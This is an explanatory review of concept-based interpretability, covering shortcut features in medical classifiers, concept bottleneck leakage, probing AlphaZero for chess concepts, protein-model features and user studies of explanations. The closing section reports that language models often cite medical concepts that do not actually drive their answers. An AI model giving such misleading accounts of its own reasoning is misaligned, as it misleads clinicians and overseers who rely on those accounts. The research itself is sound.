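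A neuron that contributes a lot is a likely shortcut if it is close to a spurious description. If it matches no description, it responds to something nobody listed, and a person can look at its crops to find out what. Dreyer and colleagues used this method to compare a melanoma classifier with the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to judge a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. A single photograph can't show evolution, so even a perfect classifier of photographs could follow only part of the rule.

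Like machine-made labels, SemanticLens depends on a second model. A general model may place "fused glands" wrongly, as CONCH mistook fat for fibrous tissue. A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, and the average of its crops may then resemble none of them. Dreyer and colleagues say one can instead apply the method to the directions of a sparse autoencoder, which may separate such mixtures better.

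### The expert's questions and the machine's candidates

Kim's doctor brings her own questions to the model, about fused glands or chemotherapy. This has advantages over a search. She can predict the answers in advance, as the pathologist did, and she knows what a wrong answer would mean for a patient. A search produces clusters of images that someone has to interpret afterwards. Some clusters may have no name because experts have not noticed the pattern yet, as has happened in chess.

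But Yeh and colleagues warn that the concepts people suggest may encode confirmation bias. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues shows what happens when nobody suspects the fault.

The two approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues describe a kind of discovery in which software only proposes candidate directions and experts label the ones they find meaningful. The pathologist could go further and treat each label as a hypothesis to test. If a search produced a group of bluish segments, she would collect her own examples of the stain, predict that it should not affect the model's output, and recolour some slides to test that prediction.

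### Models built around concepts

A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid this problem by predicting a score for each listed concept and then calculating its answer from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the answer changes. In theory, the list leaves out nothing the model uses, because the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores.

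In practice, other information can pass through the concept scores themselves, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose the tissue classifier were a bottleneck model and gave these invented scores for fused glands:

| Slide | Score for fused glands | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Fused glands, bluish | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fused glands, no tint | 0.8 | 1 |
| Separate glands, bluish | 0.2 | 0 |
| Separate glands, no tint | 0.1 | 0 |

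Every concept score is right once the pathologist rounds it, so a test of concept accuracy wouldn't detect the error. But a blue tint always adds 0.1 to the score for fused glands, and if the final step gives that score a large weight, a blue slide receives a noticeably higher cancer score. When the pathologist corrects the fused-glands score by hand, she also removes the 0.1 added by the tint, so the change in the cancer score doesn't show the effect of fused glands alone.

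Training encourages leakage when the concept list is incomplete. If the two medical concepts allow an accuracy of at most 0.80 and the images allow 0.92, training for accuracy favors concept scores that carry some of the extra information in the images. This also helps explain how the bottleneck systems that Schmalwasser and colleagues studied could answer almost perfectly from badly wrong concept scores.

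Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 closes this channel but usually lowers accuracy, and the remaining mistakes may still vary with the stain. Another idea is to make the scores for different concepts uncorrelated. According to the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues, other researchers found that leakage persisted, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on one another in more complicated ways. Those researchers proposed a stricter condition, reducing the information that the scores share.

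Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, take the opposite route and let the model choose its own concepts. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers. Everything that reaches the answer therefore goes through the discovered concepts, of which there are 8,192 or 16,384. The classifier also uses a special kind of layer, called B-cos, that acts on each input as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the input. As a result, the score for a class splits exactly into contributions:

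score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

In one picture of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". When the model mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, the list of contributions showed that the scores for both sports drew on concepts such as the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs.

Adding the autoencoder to the B-cos networks lowered their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by less than three percentage points. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the networks' original channels. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by earlier measures of importance.

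All the information FaCT uses passes through its concepts, but they come without names, and each may be a mixture of several things. When the researchers used software to label six of them with common English words, it labelled the concept for limbs "flexible". Removing a concept also changes the weights of the others, so its contribution to a score is not the amount the score would fall without it. If the hospital bought such a model, the list of contributions to a cancer score might include a concept for blue-tinted tissue. The pathologist would have to recognise it among thousands of concepts, then recolour the slide to learn how much the diagnosis depends on it.

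## Checking models that may know more than people

In the tests so far, the pathologist has used her own judgement as the standard and counted every difference from it as a fault in the classifier. This is reasonable while she is more accurate than the classifier. But a model that outperforms the experts must sometimes give different answers from theirs, and this kind of check would penalise it for being right when they are wrong.

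Agreement is also harder to interpret, because a model may use all of an expert's concepts and still owe its advantage to something else. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. It sets computing power aside and calls the other two superhuman knowledge.

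Much of the research on this problem uses chess. Programs have outplayed the best human players for decades, people have written down centuries of theory, and anyone can test a disputed move by analysing what follows from it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In DeepMind's program AlphaZero, a neural network estimates the result of the game from each position and gives every possible move a probability, and a search uses these estimates to explore continuations. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether human concepts appear in the network anyway. The team included Been Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

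The inputs were positions from 100,000 human games, and a formula defined each concept. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written rules for scoring features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 formulas for simpler features, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

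Each of the network's 20 main layers has 16,384 activations, so an ordinary regression could easily fit accidents in the data. McGrath and colleagues therefore used sparse linear probes. For a numerical concept with value c and a layer with activations z, they chose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. They scored each probe on new positions with

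r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than the average. They repeated this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network, over a million training steps. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate improved throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead before the search begins. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer.

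The researchers also related the concepts to the network's estimate of the result, using the formula

estimated result ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. When the concepts were just the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material (the value of the pieces on the board) became important first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000.

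Kramnik gave a similar account before he had seen the measurements, based only on games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it judged material better, and that later versions were better at king safety. His agreement with the regressions is more convincing than it would have been if he had already known their results.

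Some of the most informative results were the probe's mistakes. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the predicted score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues through a sequence of captures, so its scoring formula does not need to account for the next one. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through a sequence, so its network has to account for the next capture. Neither score is a mistake about chess, because the two programs divide the work between search and scoring differently. The researchers chose these positions by a fixed cutoff, but they expect that most large errors elsewhere will be ordinary failures of the probe.

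### AlphaZero's openings and human openings

McGrath and colleagues also compared how opening play developed in AlphaZero and in human history. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each move. Entropy is 0 bits if every game starts with the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 possible first moves are equally common.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
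| Human games | 0.33 bits (1400 to 1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the twentieth century) |
| AlphaZero, three training runs | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits (after a million steps) |

People at first favoured opening by moving the king's pawn two squares and slowly added other first moves, whereas AlphaZero began by playing every first move and later dropped most of them. These trends are clearly opposite, although the early human figure rests on only 135 recorded games, and the final figures are not strictly comparable because the training procedure deliberately adds some random moves to AlphaZero's games.

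In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black than the usual pawn move. Then Kramnik took it up at the highest level, and it became fashionable. AlphaZero came to prefer the Berlin in two of four training runs, with probabilities of 93% and 89%. A check against the older expert opinion would have wrongly counted this preference as an error. In the other two runs, AlphaZero preferred the traditional pawn move about as strongly. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so a strong preference in one training run may reflect a nearly arbitrary choice rather than knowledge that experts lack. Training the model again is a simple way to check whether the preference is arbitrary.

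### Detecting a concept and knowing its role

McGrath and colleagues describe their probe results as correlations and say that no value of r² marks the point where a concept is definitely present. Stockfish 8 is also a somewhat arbitrary standard, because another engine or a grandmaster would score the same positions differently. The researchers also point out that interventions are difficult in chess because the rules tie concepts together. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check.

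Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the method on boards small enough for modest computers. They trained one network on a 4-by-5 board and another on a 6-by-6 board. They probed each network for four concepts, using 250,000 positions that showed the concept and 250,000 that did not.

Both networks represented material advantage. People use this concept to predict who will win, but Hammersborg and Strümke say they cannot guarantee that their networks make the same connection. A probe for material advantage worked on the 6-by-6 network before training, so the probe's success on that network is weak evidence of knowledge about chess.

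The smaller network only weakly represented whether the player was in check, although check determines which moves are legal. The researchers think this is most likely because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is much smaller on this board than on larger ones. The network still played well. Almost all of its games against itself were draws, which is the result the researchers had calculated for perfect play on this board. This does not quite prove that it played perfectly, since both sides could miss the same wins. But it does suggest that a weak representation of an expert's concept does not by itself show that a model plays badly.

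### Whether human concepts fade in later layers

Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (the effect of having different combinations of pieces) were easy to predict from AlphaZero's early layers but much harder to predict from later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses the information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. For material, they also think AlphaZero may assign the pieces different values than Stockfish does.

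In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a similar pattern. They infer that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. They studied an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search, and probed it for six concepts. These included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares from which the opponent cannot easily drive a knight away. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65% by layer 15.

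The probes alone cannot show that late layers work in an inhuman way. Late layers have to produce a move, and they can drop a concept once it has affected the choice, just as the network in the earlier example could drop fused glands after computing G × S. One would have to find out what the late layers compute instead.

Concepts do not always fade, either. Schut and colleagues took concepts from the same set of test positions and looked for them in AlphaZero's layer 19, just before the network splits into its two outputs. A concept's vector should give higher values to positions with the concept than to positions without it. This held for 92% of new comparisons in layer 19 and 90% in a layer that helps choose the move. Lomasov and colleagues adapted their own best method from this one. Size may explain part of the difference in results, since they probed 1,024 activations at a time and layer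 19 has 16,384.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless, using 240 positions labelled by strong players. The probes' accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9% for control of the centre. The researchers describe drops of 10 to 20%, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points across all methods. They attribute the drops to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. But they had trained these probes on ordinary chess, so the probes may have failed to carry over even where the network's concepts did. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did worse than probes for ordinary chess, but they had far fewer examples. The best reason to suspect that the problem lies in the network is that it also plays Chess960 much worse.

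Results from other chess networks are mixed, and a deeper layer is not necessarily a less human one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reads a choice of moves from each layer of a 15-layer network. In the last few layers, the preference for some Stockfish concepts rises steadily, while for others it falls. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players, including their mistakes. Deeper layers become involved as the skill level rises, which the study compares to the way people plan further ahead as they improve.

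### Searching for what only the machine knows

Probing for a list of human concepts can find only knowledge that people and the machine share. Schut and colleagues call the set of things people know H and the set of things the machine knows M. They wanted concepts from M − H, the part that only the machine has, and searched for them in AlphaZero as follows:

1. Find positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, with clearly different playing strengths, prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something the program learned late.
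2. Run the search on each position, and record the continuation that AlphaZero chose and some inferior ones that it rejected.
3. Find the sparsest vector v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected continuations. For a plan that avoids something, reverse the inequality.
4. Keep the vector only if another network can learn from it.
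5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

The fourth step tests whether a concept can be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on the final version's moves in some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they had learned something specific to the concept. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

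For the fifth step, the researchers recorded the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They found the main directions in each set and tried to rebuild the concept's vector from the first k of them:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a vector only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

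An idea that every grandmaster knows but seldom has a chance to play would still count as "novel" here, because it would be rare in human games. All the activations also come from AlphaZero's network, which may encode its own games in more detail because it learned from them. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions spanned more dimensions than the human ones (8,269 against 7,857), although the raw boards spanned almost the same number. This difference is consistent with the network encoding knowledge that people lack, but it does not identify any such knowledge.

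### Four grandmasters

The stronger test was whether experts could learn the concepts. Schut and colleagues recruited Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all world champions in some form of chess. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

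The percentages in the paper correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance would rarely produce such a gain if the puzzles were independent, but puzzles for the same concept are not independent. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

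In one puzzle, a player developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it. In some continuations, this allowed White to give up the queen for a lasting advantage. The player, who called AlphaZero's idea "clever", solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards. The teaching did not always work. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but rejected it in a later puzzle for the same concept.

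Schut and colleagues warn that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. They also noticed that in the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. That would make the scores too low.

A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Some of the student networks studied random positions, but all four grandmasters studied the concepts. They may have learned only AlphaZero's general style, or that the answer would be an unusual move. A second group that studied other AlphaZero games would separate these explanations. Matching AlphaZero's choice is also not quite the same as playing better chess. Still, the results show that strong players could follow many of AlphaZero's ideas once they had seen them, and found some of them new.

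Schut and colleagues suggest why the players and AlphaZero disagreed. People rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which make some plans hard to see. People also have different aims from AlphaZero, so the two can disagree without either making a mistake. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and isn't penalized for winning slowly, whereas a tired player with a clock running may sensibly choose a simpler move that is slightly worse in theory.

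### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues conclude from differences like these that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary. Their premise is that people and machines understand the world through different concepts. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues think the move probably reflected a general concept that nobody yet understands. If people describe such concepts with existing words, they will tend to assume that the human meaning fits. The researchers therefore propose new words that people can combine with ordinary language. These words should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

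They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent this word. One of these words stood for answers that Gemma rates highly. When the researchers used it to ask for an extremely good answer, Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. In that case, Gemma refused a request for a recipe, and the answers it rated lowest were often refusals.

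The experiment shows that a new word can change what a model does. It is weaker evidence that people need new words to understand the model, because the researchers could state in plain English what they learned about refusals.

Hewitt and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a longer description in existing words would be enough. They concede that such descriptions may be possible but think they would be too cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one. The chess study supports both sides. The grandmaster explained AlphaZero's bishop move in ordinary chess terms. But Schut and colleagues' summary of the whole concept, roughly that players should improve their own pieces while restricting their opponent's, would hardly help a player find the move, and the researchers taught the concept with examples instead.

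Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts without any special effort. This happened with AlphaZero's piece values, even without human data. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and model concepts may narrow as models approach human ability, then widen once they pass it. They also argue that a complete map of a model's parts would not be enough to explain how it works. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough to explain how the worm works.

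People checking a model can follow part of this advice without accepting the whole argument. If a search finds an unfamiliar feature, a neutral label such as "pattern 12" is safer than "inflammation" until someone has tested what the feature responds to.

### Protein features with and without a known match

Biology offers far more unlabelled features than chess. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing ones, much as a language model predicts words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of one such model, ESM-2. This turned each layer's 320 neurons into more than 10,000 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of what biologists know about proteins, such as where other molecules bind.

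The researchers counted a match when a feature and a concept had an F1 score above 0.5. F1 is 1 only if the feature is active wherever the concept applies and nowhere else. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with 46 of the original neurons. The features covered at most 143 of the 433 concepts. The matches with biological concepts depend on what the model learned, because none remained when the researchers shuffled the model's weights, although hundreds of features still matched a single type of amino acid.

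The number of matches also depends on the scoring. One feature was active at two positions in a type of protein region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active on only 1.1% of the amino acids in these regions, but Simon and Zou counted regions instead, and it was active in 100% of them. Counting by region is reasonable for a feature that marks one characteristic spot, but a match then does not mean that the feature and the concept cover the same amino acids.

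Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the features across layers. A missing label doesn't show that a feature represents something unknown to biologists. Some unlabelled features were active on glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes that the labels had missed. Simon and Zou propose using such features to find annotations missing from the database. Other features may combine several things, or represent regularities that help to predict amino acids but have no function in the cell. Some may represent patterns that biologists have not yet noticed, but only experiments on the proteins can show which.

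### The model's error or the expert's blind spot

An unexplained feature in the tissue classifier would leave the pathologist with the same question. Suppose that a search finds a group of image segments with loose, wavy tissue around the glands, and that editing the slides confirms that this tissue raises the malignancy score. She has never treated it as a sign of cancer. (The tissue and the numbers that follow are invented.)

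Suppose a pathologist and a classifier disagree about a slide. If the labels in the hospital's archive came from pathologists who looked at the same slides, she can't use them to find out who is right, because they will usually match her judgment. She needs an outcome that neither she nor the classifier decided, such as whether the patient later developed cancer.

She finds 100 patients whose slides she would call healthy but whose wavy tissue made the classifier report cancer. Within five years, 30 of them had cancer, compared with 5 of 100 similar patients whom she would also call healthy but who didn't have the wavy tissue. Her judgement is the same for both groups, so the tissue provides information she had missed.

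This still does not rule out a shortcut. Perhaps one clinic treats the sickest patients and also prepares its slides in a way that loosens the tissue. A shortcut, as defined earlier, is a feature that an expert would not count as a reason, but that definition cannot settle a case where the expert's judgement is itself in doubt. She has to find out whether the pattern holds when the circumstances change:

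| Further test | Result that suggests an expert's blind spot | Result that suggests a model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Compare patients within the same clinic | Wavy tissue still predicts cancer | The difference disappears |
| Prepare new samples from the same patients by another method | The tissue is still wavy | The waves disappear |
| Follow patients at other hospitals | Wavy tissue predicts cancer there too | It does not |
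| Teach the sign to some pathologists and unrelated signs to others | The first group predicts new patients' outcomes better | Both groups do equally well |

The last test includes a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked, and scores people against outcomes rather than the model's answers. A failure on this test would be the least conclusive result in the table, because a real sign can still be hard for people to see.

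Follow-up data are also biased, because a doctor's diagnosis affects the patient's later care. Patients diagnosed with cancer receive treatment, which changes their outcomes, while those considered healthy may get fewer examinations, so some cancers go unrecorded. The comparison works best if both groups had the same care and the same number of later examinations.

Chess players can often resolve a disagreement in an afternoon with a strong engine, but the pathologist may have to wait five years. Until then, the classifier's good record elsewhere is not enough to show that it is right about the wavy tissue. Even copies of AlphaZero, which is far stronger than any person, differed on the Berlin defence.

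## Judging whether the check helps its users

The pathologist now knows that her classifier uses fused glands, but also that it uses the stain and fails to discount fused glands after treatment. Her colleagues, who will see its answers every day, have run none of these tests. Kim's proposal depends on the assumption that people understand a model better once they have found human knowledge in it. The pathologist can't tell whether this is true of her colleagues by measuring activations, because it depends on how people understand the model.

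### Four outcomes that can come apart

After seeing the results of a check, users might:

- predict the model's outputs better
- notice more of its errors
- make better decisions with its help
- merely trust it more

Trust is the easiest of these to measure, since a questionnaire is enough, but it was not Kim's goal for interpretability. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* makes a similar point, citing an earlier review that argued clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

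Better decisions are a more convincing result, but decisions can improve even as people get worse at noticing errors. In an invented example, the pathologist's colleagues accept or reject the classifier's answer on 100 slides, and rejecting it means giving the opposite diagnosis.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that colleagues accept | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that colleagues accept | 50% | 80% |
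| Correct diagnoses when the classifier is right on 90 slides | 77 | 83 |
| Correct diagnoses when the classifier is right on 60 slides | 68 | 62 |

In the third row, explanations lead to six more correct diagnoses, although the colleagues now catch only 20% of the classifier's errors instead of 50%. They do better because they agree more often with a classifier that is usually right. If the hospital starts receiving slides with a different stain and the classifier becomes less accurate, as in the last row, agreeing more often leads to six fewer correct diagnoses. A study therefore has to report separately what people do when the model is wrong.

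### Saliency maps and fifty users

In a user study for the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them saliency maps for two of the networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. One network had learned from correct captions and the other from random ones. Each person judged one network in six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

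The maps conveyed the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People said they were very confident in similar shares of their right and wrong answers. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right concept, the other did not, so a user's conclusion could depend on which map she saw.

This is good evidence against relying on these maps, but it does not show that people do better with TCAV. Kim and colleagues compared participants' reading of the maps with scores that TCAV had computed, which the participants never saw. Giving a second group the scores would not be much of a test, because they could answer by picking the higher number. A harder task would be to predict the network's answer for a picture of a cab with the caption "cucumber".

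Two experiments described earlier did show people concepts. In one, TCAV scores led people to reject a faulty dog-breed classifier mainly when a warning had already made them suspicious. In the other, lists of concepts helped people predict a scene classifier's answers only slightly more than example images did.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use language models in their place. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, measured how well a language model could predict a classifier's answers after seeing explanations. Researchers call this simulatability. The procedure has three steps:

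1. Describe the task to the language model, with or without a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. Show it some texts with the classifier's answers, with or without the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. Give it new texts without explanations and ask what the classifier would answer.

The score is the share of new texts for which the guess matches the classifier's answer. The last step leaves out explanations because they could reveal the answer.

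The classifiers sorted texts, such as biographies by profession, and software found the concepts. The researchers tried 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. When they gave the language model the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers think it ignored the concepts. It can identify a surgeon's biography without any information about how the classifier decides. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Across all settings, however, two of the five methods for finding concepts ranked below giving no explanation.

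Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they concede there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. Using language models in place of people also limits the study to the first of the four outcomes, because a model's score cannot show whether a doctor would become overconfident or stop looking for errors.

Even as a measure of prediction, the score can be misleading. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other language models and more kinds of explanation. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Always giving the correct label would therefore score 0.5, yet language models that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. These models must have matched at least 40% of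 the classifier's mistakes without any information about it, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

Explanations usually changed these scores only slightly. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as words that count against the class. Both methods scored 0.712 on average. The gains were clearest on a harder task, telling apart easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance.

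Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. The researchers added an explanation whose only concepts were the class names. It linked Class_0 to "surgeon", which reveals what the label means but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation scored higher than all the other concept methods. The language models in this study were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

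People can take the first shortcut too. The tissue classifier is right on 92% of slides, so a colleague who ignored the explanations and diagnosed each slide well would predict most of its answers. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model is wrong. A study of the pathologist's colleagues would also need these cases, because in them a colleague who understands the classifier would predict a different answer from one who only diagnoses the slide well.

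### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on clinicians. Dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles with the characteristics they use for diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The researchers then trained a network to detect these characteristics. Their system diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two characteristics that indicate melanoma, so the named concepts determined its answer by design, as in a concept bottleneck model.

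The study had 116 participants. In its three phases, clinicians diagnosed images on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and an explanation that named the characteristics and outlined where they were. Accuracy in the table is the average of two shares, the share of melanomas that clinicians diagnosed correctly and the share of moles that they diagnosed correctly.

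| Measure | With diagnosis only | With explanation too | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | no |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% | yes |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | no |
| Confidence in their own diagnosis | – | 12% higher | yes |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis | – | 18% higher | yes |

The system's diagnosis alone had raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2%. Adding explanations made them more confident and more trusting, but not measurably more accurate. With explanations, clinicians also agreed with wrong diagnoses more often, though this rise may be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so a considerable increase is also possible.

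Chanda and colleagues welcome the higher trust because it could encourage clinics to adopt such systems. Without better decisions, this is hard to count as a benefit to patients. The last phase introduced the system's confidence along with the explanations, so the study does not isolate the effect of the concepts.

When a clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician trusted the system somewhat more if the characteristics it cited overlapped with those the clinician had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The researchers suggest this was because the system often explained its diagnosis of a mole with the label "melanoma simulator", which many clinicians did not accept.

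A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per person. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better and 20 did worse. The improvement was not significant among the 25 whose eye movements the researchers recorded with a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam.

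The researchers offer several reasons why this study found a gain when the first did not. The newer system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists had no task besides diagnosis. But the dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first and then diagnosed the same images again. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom remember medical images, but practice with the task could still help a doctor who has forgotten them.

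In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated how far a pregnancy had advanced. Explanations did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model, but their confidence rose. The researchers think some participants may have been more confident because they were doing the task for the third time. Comparing a group that sees explanations with a separate group that doesn't would avoid this problem.

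Other studies of concept explanations with clinicians are mostly small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed six. In the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. Another, with seven radiologists reading prostate scans, reported positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. Two studies of explanations that highlight parts of the image, with ten radiologists each, found low trust and no improvement in detecting lesions. This comparison favours concepts, but the studies differed in design, and rating an explanation as useful is closer to trusting it than to making a better decision.

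Explanations can help people notice errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), people without medical training read radiology reports. In some cases where both they and the system were initially wrong, the explanation of the system's wrong answer led them to the right one. But three of eleven studies in the 2026 review reported over-reliance or biased judgement, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

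### Confirmation bias and familiar names

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that agrees with one's existing beliefs. Chanda and colleagues describe it in people who read saliency maps. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the system used that feature, although the map does not show which feature the system used.

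They hope to avoid this by naming the feature. A name tells people what the explanation is supposed to mean, but it can also lead them to accept a result they would otherwise question. If the pathologist reports that "direction 7" raises the cancer score, her colleagues will ask what direction 7 responds to. If she calls it "fused glands", they will think they already know, and may not ask whether it responds to look-alikes or the stain.

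Language models often cite plausible medical concepts that explain little about their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the concepts that models cited for their answers to clinical questions affected those answers. Only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts and 31.8% of 170 anatomy concepts did. In one case, a model cited both heart defects and unusual physical features present from birth. A doctor would have no obvious reason to doubt either, but only the heart defects affected the model's answer.

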